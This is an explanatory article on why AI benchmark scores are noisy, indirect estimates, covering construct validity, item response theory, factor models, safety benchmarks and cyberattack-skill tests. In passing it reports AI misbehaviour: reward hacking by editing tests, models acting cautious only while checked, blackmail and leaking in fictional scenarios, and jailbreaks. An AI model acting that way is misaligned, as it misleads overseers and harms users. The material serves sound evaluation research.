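# Why AI benchmarks give only noisy, indirect estimates: tests of cyberattack skill, instruction following and reward hacking

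## What a benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks today test large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to choose which techniques to pursue. Lawmakers have also begun to rely on benchmarks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act includes them in several of its main provisions.

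Almost everyone who reads a benchmark score wants to know about a general ability, such as whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file a tax return or price insurance, not how it did on one particular list of problems. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report performance on the problems as if it were the same thing as the ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a benchmark result looks like a direct measurement but is an inference that already assumes some theory of what being capable at the task means.

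### From construct to claim

The property a benchmark is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning, is called its construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the benchmark's makers operationalise it by turning it into concrete tasks and a scoring rule. A model attempts the tasks, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) decides which attempts succeed. The evaluator adds these verdicts up into a score, and somebody uses the score to make a claim about the construct. Error can enter at every step, even in a simple and carefully made benchmark.

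GSM8K is one of those. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) as a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 for testing and left the rest for training. In one training problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to give her total. It must halve 48 to get 24, then add the two months to get 72. The problems take two to eight steps, and the team thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

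Cobbe and colleagues presented the collection as a test of "informal reasoning ability", but they say that much of the difficulty lies in reading the problems properly. A low score may therefore come from poor reading as much as from poor reasoning. The problems look sound, because people wrote them from scratch, other workers solved them as a check, and the team estimated that fewer than 2% contained errors serious enough to invalidate them.

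A model's score can depend heavily on how it attempts the problems. The team trained a model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to write out its working before answering, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained it to give only the answer, it solved 5.2% of the same problems, with the same grader.

The grader checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches 72 by faulty reasoning passes, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. Carro and colleagues warn evaluators not to confuse a criterion (here, sound reasoning) with the metric that stands in for it (here, a matching number), because anyone who treats the two as the same can no longer ask whether the metric suits the purpose. The same model can also have two accurate scores that measure different things. The OpenAI team reported both the share of problems that a model solved with a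 single guess and the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses.

The last element is the claim drawn from the score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more wary of extending its results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They also cite work in which models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Such leaks, known as contamination, can raise a model's score without improving its mathematical ability.

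### Capability and propensity

GSM8K tests a capability, which is what a system can do when it tries and has adequate means. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction informally. Capabilities and propensities need opposite kinds of test.

When testing for a capability, the evaluator wants the model's best attempt. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks to avoid assuming that a model is an agent with aims. On this definition, repeated success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that repeatedly solves a kind of problem can evidently solve it, whereas one that fails may lack the skill, or it may have been given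 a poorly written prompt, lacked a tool or refused to take part. Evaluators therefore spend effort on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. They can seldom be sure that they have done enough, and the research agenda *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

A propensity test measures what a model usually does, not the best it can do. The evaluator builds a situation with more than one way forward, leaves the model to act without steering it, and counts what it does over many trials. Pressing the model hard toward one option would spoil the measurement. If a model lies after an evaluator has pressed it to lie, the result shows that it can lie, but not how often it would lie without that pressure.

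Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add another difference between capabilities and propensities. More of a capability never hurts on tasks that call for it, while a propensity can do harm when there is too much or too little of it. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless system takes the 1% chance, an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, and only a system with moderate risk aversion picks the 50% chance, which pays the most on average. A test that assumes more is better will therefore mismeasure a propensity, because success depends on keeping it within a certain range.

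Most existing propensity tests report a single rate, such as the share of answers that show a bias. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this rate depends on which situations the test makers included, that many tests ask a model what it would do instead of putting it where its choice has consequences, and that when situations differ in difficulty, an apparent tendency may be incompetence. To address the last problem, they wrote questions so easy that skill could hardly affect the answers. Using these questions, they found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately increased or decreased the tendencies they tested, and a model's unprompted habits may be harder to estimate.

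Cyberattack skill is a capability. People ask about it to learn what an attacker could get out of a model, and an attacker will keep trying if the model's first attempt is low-effort.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way the task's designer did not intend. For example, a coding model asked to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead. Reward hacking is a propensity, so the aim is to measure how often a model does this when it could also complete the task honestly. Skill still affects the result, because a model too weak to find a loophole will show no reward hacking, even if it would have used one.

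Instruction following depends on both a model's skill and its priorities. Suppose a user asks for a summary in exactly 50 words. The model needs the skill to keep count, and it has to prioritize the limit even when the material seems to need 80 words. A 63-word answer fails whether the model miscounted or gave the limit too little priority, and evaluators cannot tell which happened from the word count alone.

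### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence for a claim about the construct. The term comes from psychology, where testers have long had to measure things that nobody can see, such as personality. Its classic statement is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). In an example from Harding and Sharadin, Kevin says that he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Someone tests him on Yuan dynasty vases instead, and he does well. His result is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds of vase, and the two kinds of forgery, resemble each other.

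Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a test of its construct, as school word problems look like a test of mathematical reasoning. It has content validity if its tasks cover everything important in the construct. Questions from a calculator-free exam don't, because the examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work by hand. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour outside the test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checked for this by comparing models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their actual responses, and found a gap between the two. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same construct, so two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order. It has discriminant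 validity if its results don't agree in this way with those of tests of different constructs, so a benchmark of social bias should not simply reproduce the ranking from a reasoning benchmark.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, a test of social bias. For example, an item might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. When models were scored by accuracy, the measure developers usually report, BBQ's rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with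 the other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Capability benchmarks did little better. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as rankings within either group agreed with each other. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared construct did. But refusal and over-refusal benchmarks ranked models differently, as their makers had intended, because models that refuse many harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones.

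Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability that helps on nearly every test could produce much of the overlap, and their analysis does not remove its effect. They also note that low agreement among safety benchmarks may only mean that "bias" or "refusal" covers several different things. They left out every benchmark that needs more than one exchange with the model, so their results do not cover the long, tool-using tasks that evaluators now use to test cyberattack skill.

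### How benchmark makers handle validity

Bean and colleagues examined how much attention benchmark builders pay to these matters. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A panel of 29 expert reviewers then kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

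Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Among the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer a question asked in plain English. About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

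That last figure is probably the most damaging, because it depends least on a reviewer's opinion and the fault would be easy to fix. On a test of 1,000 problems, a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points from the choice of problems alone. A one-point lead over another model may therefore be due to chance, and most of these papers gave readers no way to tell.

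The other figures should be read with some caution. The papers stop in 2024 and come only from academic conferences, so the review misses benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and these companies do much of the testing for dangerous capabilities. The automatic screening may also have excluded relevant papers. Agreement between reviewers was moderate. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure of 47.8% of definitions could therefore be off by several percentage points, but it seems safe to conclude that a large share of benchmarks rest on disputed concepts.

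### The dispute over what validity is

All this assumes an account of what makes a test valid, but philosophers and psychologists have never agreed on one. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) describes three accounts and argues for the oldest.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but have little to do with emotional intelligence. On this view, a test of reasoning is valid if its scores show that pattern when compared with scores for the other abilities.

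Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. Establishing it requires a sound argument for every step from the score to that interpretation and use. The same GSM8K result might justify choosing a model as a homework helper but not trusting it with a company's accounts.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a simpler standard that is much harder to meet. On their causal account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard, but researchers still disagree about whether a reasoning test does, even for humans.

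Freiesleben thinks the causal account asks too much of language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. He also objects that Messick and Kane make validity depend on so many considerations, including ethical consequences, that they nearly leave out the question of what a test measures. Kane himself grants that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben adds that the network approach is more practical for language models than for people, because psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of abilities, whereas researchers can run any number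 of tests on a language model.

Borsboom argued, long before language models, that correlations, however strong, are not enough to show that a test is valid. Freiesleben agrees that they do not prove a cause, but answers that a real causal structure would produce the expected correlations. A test that fails to show them is therefore doubtful on both the correlational and the causal view of validity.

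A more awkward problem is where the network should come from. Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard account of how human mental abilities are organized, but admits that language models' abilities may be organized differently. Some studies find models that reason very well but have poor working memory. Even in psychology, according to Schimmack in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have ever tested their measures against such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A network for reasoning can at least draw on a century of research on human subjects, while one for reward hacking would have to start largely from guesses.

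When scores don't fit the network of expected relationships, the data don't show which is wrong. For example, Desai and colleagues found an overlap between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The benchmarks may be poor, or reasoning and knowledge may not be separate abilities in a language model as they are in people. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still a young craft.

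## How an underlying ability or tendency is estimated from scores

Every score used to compare models or benchmarks depends partly on luck. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a task on one run and fail the same task on the next. If model A solves a task in 6 of 10 runs and model B solves it in 3 of 10, ten runs each are too few to tell whether A is better at the task.

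The 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small counts, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result. It runs from about 31% to 83% for A and from about 11% to 60% for B. Two such ranges can overlap even when the true rates differ, so Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts directly, is a better check. By this test, chance alone would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.37). A is still more likely to have the higher true rate, but the evidence for this is weak.

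If the same rates held in larger samples, 12 against 6 in 20 runs each would give a p-value of about 0.11, and 18 against 9 in 30 runs each would give about 0.04. Thirty runs per model is a lot when each run is a long attack on a simulated network. Small samples are even less informative about rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 10 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of misbehaviour still extends to 28%.

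### Runs, tasks and models

Extra runs remove only one kind of luck. The other kind comes from which tasks happened to go into the benchmark. If n is the number of tasks and k the number of runs on each, the variance of the average score is

variance = V_tasks / n + V_runs / (n × k)

V_tasks is how much the model's success rate varies from task to task, and V_runs is how much results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term.

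If a model succeeds 90% of the time on each task in half of a large pool and 10% of the time on each task in the other half, its true average is 50%. With one run on each of 40 tasks drawn at random from the pool, its score will typically miss that average by about 7.9 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce the typical error to 6.5 points, and even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.3. One run on each of 160 tasks reduces it to 4.0 points and takes 160 runs instead of 400.

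The size of the error therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only about how the model does on those 40 tasks, the first term, which comes from the choice of tasks, can be ignored, and ten runs per task leave an error of about 1.5 points. A claim about how good the model is at tasks of that kind has to include both terms. Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both.

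Results also depend partly on which models happen to be tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings on safety benchmarks for AI agents, using a correlation that is +1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. With seven models, the correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64, which suggested that models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of +0.5 or above, or −0.5 or below. They ran each model only once per benchmark, so variation between runs would add to this uncertainty.

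### The logistic model of ability

Even a score with no luck in it depends on how hard the tasks were. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates the test-taker from the test. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the probability P that a model succeeds at a task:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ (theta) is the model's ability. The task's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is exactly one half. The task's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises around b. When a is large, almost every model below b fails and almost every model above it succeeds. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For multiple-choice questions, some researchers add a third parameter so that the curve levels off at the success rate of guessing.

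The abilities, difficulties and discriminations are all unknown in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. This puts models on one scale even if they attempted different tasks, as long as enough of the tasks overlap. The scale is partly a convention. The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction.

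*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to the responses of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a response as a success if the benchmark rewarded it. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold across the questions in each benchmark, but an ordinary percentage score gives every question the same weight.

The formula also shows what goes wrong when a benchmark saturates. The table gives how many of 40 tasks models of different ability should solve when every task has a = 1.

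| Ability θ | Solved when b = 0 | Solved when b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 39.9 | 29.2 |

On the easier tasks, an increase in ability from 0 to 2 adds about 15 solutions, while an increase from 4 to 6 adds only 0.6. The score of the model at 4 typically varies by about 0.8 tasks between runs by chance alone, so a single run can't separate the two best models. The harder tasks separate them easily, but the two weakest models score almost equally badly on those tasks.

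An evaluator learns most from a question that the model has about an even chance of passing. In the logistic model, one question provides a²P(1 − P) of information, where P is the model's chance of passing and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is largest at P = 0.5. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to build adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the model's answers so far. On several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way were enough to recover the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

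The fitted statistical model can also reveal odd patterns of answers. An AI model that passes hard questions and fails easy ones is suspicious even if its total score looks normal. The same team told AI models to be as cautious as possible during part of a test, to imitate a system that behaves better when somebody is checking. Their method caught at least 80% of these cases but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It works less well when a model acts cautious throughout the test, because its answers look like those of a model that is normally that cautious. To detect this, the auditor needs an earlier estimate for comparison.

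### A two-sided model for tendencies

The logistic curve only ever rises, which suits a capability but not a propensity such as risk aversion in the earlier choice between gambles. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replace the single difficulty b with an interval, from b_l to b_u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency. The first curve is low when the model has too little of it, and the second is low when the model has too much. For the gambles, the team sets the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1 and the team's final scaling, a model at −1 picks the best gamble essentially every time, a model at 1 picks it about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4% of the time.

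The curves must be scaled so that even a model with the ideal tendency is not predicted to fail questions with narrow intervals. Suppose a model that prefers red must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red can make the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot held $200, the model could have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. The first question has a narrower interval, but a model with the right tendency should get both right. So the team makes the curves steeper for narrow intervals by replacing a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the interval's width. They then set A = 1/σ(a′r)², which makes P exactly 1 in the middle of the interval and keeps it near 0.5 at both ends.

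The capability model is a special case, in which a model can never have too much of the tendency. If b_u rises without limit, the falling curve approaches 1 for every model, a′ approaches a, and A approaches 1. The formula then reduces to σ(a(θ − b_l)), the ordinary logistic formula with b_l as the difficulty.

To set the intervals, a language model, GPT-4.1, read each question alongside a written scale and judged which levels of the tendency would lead to the right answer. Ordinary item response theory would instead work them out from the results of many models. With the intervals set, only θ had to be estimated from the tested model's answers. A model's estimate therefore doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison, but it depends on GPT-4.1's judgement.

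Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four tendencies: favouring red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 questions for each and tested twelve models, ten from six open model families and two from OpenAI. They instructed each model to show each tendency at seven levels, from −3 to +3. If the method works, the estimates should rise with the instructed level. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. The results were weakest for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9 and one reached just 0.12. A low correlation might mean the model didn't follow the instruction, or that the estimate was poor.

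The team then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained one predictor on ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, and another on those ratings plus the propensity intervals. They compared the two by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On 360 reading questions, half unanswerable from the text, adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to speak beyond one's knowledge) raised the average AUROC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

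The team trained the predictors on five of six existing benchmarks, which included law-school and civil-service exams, and tested them on the sixth. Propensities added 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068) and helped for 10 of 12 models. When the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks looks real but small. It only indirectly supports the estimates of θ, because the extra information given to the predictors described the questions, not the models.

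In October 2026 some of the same researchers released a larger set of materials, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which covers 28 propensities with 8,376 machine-written questions. A second language model, which had no access to the intended intervals, matched these exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Exact matches ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. The researchers caution that they checked only whether the materials are consistent with each other, and did not estimate any AI system's propensities.

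The battery also doesn't use the most distinctive part of the two-sided model. Every intended interval extends to one end of the scale, so no single question penalizes both too much and too little of a tendency. The 28 propensities don't include reward hacking. The closest are broad traits such as conscientiousness and Machiavellianism, and nobody yet knows how well these predict whether a coding model will edit its tests.

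### Inferring several abilities at once

Both logistic models assume that one number per AI system explains its results on a set of tasks. Latent factor models allow for several. They start from many benchmark scores and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. The basic equation is

x = Lf + e

For one AI system, x is the list of its benchmark scores and f is the shorter list of its factor values. L is a table of loadings, which are measures of how strongly each factor affects each benchmark. The last term, e, covers effects specific to a single benchmark, such as confusing instructions. If two mathematics benchmarks load heavily on one factor and a history quiz doesn't, the researcher has some reason to call that factor mathematical ability. The name is the researcher's interpretation and doesn't affect the calculation.

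Kearns argues that the biggest factor in such studies often just reflects the size of the model. Larger language models do better at nearly everything, so a method for finding what makes scores move together will tend to pick up size first. Human test-takers have no equivalent of model size. Kearns points to an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results and named it "Artificial General Ability".

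Kearns tested the idea on 4,395 open models and 19 groups of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that ranges from Boolean logic to sarcasm. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. A curve based on each model's number of parameters accounted for about 47% of the differences in that factor. This link is strong, but it leaves about half of the differences unexplained, so the factor reflects more than model size.

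In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences the abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The model relates ability to score with a logistic curve instead of a straight line. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so none dominated. The model also did better than the same model without size on two standard measures that reward good fit and penalize complexity.

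However, the logistic curve is probably the main reason the dominant factor broke up. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when he included it. The three factors in his full model also still rise with size, which accounts for 38% to 55% of the differences in each.

Kearns also hid one group of problems at a time and used abilities estimated from the other groups to predict the best models' scores on the hidden one. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The advantage over the principal-components method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single group of problems about sequences of events. Kearns makes a good case that researchers should check their factors against model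 size, but his evidence that his own statistical model separates the factors from size is weaker.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to measure general capability on a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. It resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

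Models are hard to compare when they have been tested on different sets of benchmarks. Suppose an old model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and a new model has scores on the same medium benchmark and a hard one. The medium benchmark links the two, so the method can place both models and all three benchmarks on one scale. With enough links, the index can track progress long after individual benchmarks have saturated.

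The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A 20-point difference therefore equals the gap between those two models. Epoch AI also publishes a logistic curve for each benchmark, which converts an index value into an expected score. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability takes a model from low scores to high ones, so the benchmark will probably saturate quickly.

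Epoch AI argues for using a single number because benchmarks largely agree. *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This is good evidence for a strong common factor, but Kearns's objection applies too, because we can't tell from agreement alone whether that factor is a general ability or the effect of building larger models.

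Because the index is a single number, two models can also have the same value when one is better at programming and the other at writing. The index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing but not propensities, so a model that hacks its rewards at every opportunity could have the same value as one that never does.

Equal gaps between numbers on the index may also not represent equal differences in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way degrees Celsius do. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises in a straight line over time, even though their method doesn't use dates. But this result depends on the curve they chose to link capability to scores. Another reasonable curve could space the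 models differently, and the trend might no longer be straight.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares the index with the evaluation organization METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Hours are easier to understand than index points, but the index can include many more kinds of benchmark because it isn't tied to an outside unit. Different testers may also have run the same benchmark in different ways, which would make the underlying scores less comparable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web summary of the paper, Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" and lists like-for-like scores among its remaining goals.

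### Do safety benchmarks measure anything else?

If one general factor explains so much of the capability scores, it may explain safety scores too. In *Safetywashing* (2024), at that time the most extensive analysis of safety benchmarks, Ren, Basart and colleagues found that models' rankings on many of these benchmarks closely followed their general capability. They warned of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. Because of this mistake, a company could claim progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

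They doubted that good reporting habits would solve the problem. Early research on how well AI systems cope with corrupted inputs used scores that corrected for general capability, but later work gradually returned to scores that didn't. The incentive still exists. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy, which correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias, is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

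A safety benchmark whose scores correlate with capability may still be useful, because better reasoning may make a model safer in some ways. It may also make the model more dangerous. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues point out that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-2 in knowledge and coherence but might count as less safe, because only GPT-5 knows enough to help design a weapon. Scores on a good benchmark of this kind of safety should fall as capability rises.

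Work since 2024 suggests that how far scores reflect general capability depends on the benchmark, and even on how the evaluator adds up the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors in their eight benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so they can't both be general capability, although either might partly reflect it. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, whereas a general tendency to do well on tests would raise both scores.

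The three factors, however, also correspond to three kinds of grader. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal group, a simple text search graded both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group, and smaller trained scoring programs graded both in the truthfulness group. Some of the separation between the factors may therefore come from the graders. This objection applies less to the opposition between refusing and over-refusing, since language models graded both.

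Wang and colleagues compared models' safety scores with their capability, measured by two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. One of the safety benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when the team used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when the team scored the same answers only by how often the models recognized safe records as safe.

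A further flaw in R-Judge's official score, F1, is that a program can outscore some models by labelling every record "unsafe". F1 combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that are caught. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 without reading the records. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

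The team also compared the models' knowledge with their behaviour in other tests. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding that misbehaviour was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40. For resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the correlation was 0.08 in the smaller group and 0.34 in the larger one. These estimates vary too much between the groups to support a claim that capability makes models either safer or less safe.

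The best evidence that a safety benchmark measures something distinct from general knowledge comes from AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and records how much of each they complete. After the team removed the effect of knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so they should agree, and general knowledge evidently doesn't explain why they do. But AgentHarm gives a model the same credit for trying a harmful task and failing as for refusing it, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe, had the highest AgentHarm score among 18 models.

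## How tests of cyberattack skill are built and what they leave out

Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards, where they can, before testing its skill at cyberattacks. How much they can learn from the result depends on what attackers have to do in practice.

Cyberwarfare, the use of cyberattacks by states in a conflict, involves much more than breaking into computers. Suppose a government wants to stop a rival's trains on the day of an invasion. Its officials have to choose a system, such as the signals, whose failure would stop the trains. Its hackers have to get into that system, perhaps months ahead, and keep their access while the railway updates its software and changes its passwords, without being caught by its security team. On the day, they have to make the signals fail, which takes knowledge of railway equipment as well as computers. Commanders have to decide when to act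 and whether the attack is worth risking retaliation.

Most tests cover only the middle of an attack: getting in and moving from one computer to the next. They give the model its target, last hours or days, and seldom include defenders it must hide from. A real operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticized existing evaluations for being ad hoc and not considering the phases of an attack systematically. Tests have become more realistic since then, but they still largely leave out the choice of targets and the role of human commanders.

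### Questions and captured flags

In the least realistic tests, a model answers questions about security and evaluators grade its answers against a key. These tests are cheap to run, but they test knowledge, and a model that can explain a type of software flaw may be unable to find one in a program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started in 2023 with what it calls "chat-based probing" and has since moved on to tests in which the model has to act.

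In a capture-the-flag task, the model faces a deliberately vulnerable program or computer and has to recover a hidden string, the flag. The model works through an agent harness, software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. Grading is simple because it only involves checking whether the submitted string matches the flag, but a match doesn't prove that the model followed the rules.

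In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) count 40 tasks in the public set Cybench and 200 in another, NYU CTF Bench. They object that such puzzles come from idealized settings and often miss the complexity of real software. A set of 40 tasks is also small enough that the choice of tasks alone can move a score by several percentage points, as in the earlier example of a benchmark drawn from a large pool.

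AISI has its own suite of tests, with four difficulty levels from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level. AISI noted that even its expert tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may need dozens of steps across many computers.

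### Known flaws in real software

CyberGym replaces the puzzles with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The model gets a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the developers fixed it, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The median project has nearly 390,000 lines of code. Human experts need about five hours to do this kind of work from a public report.

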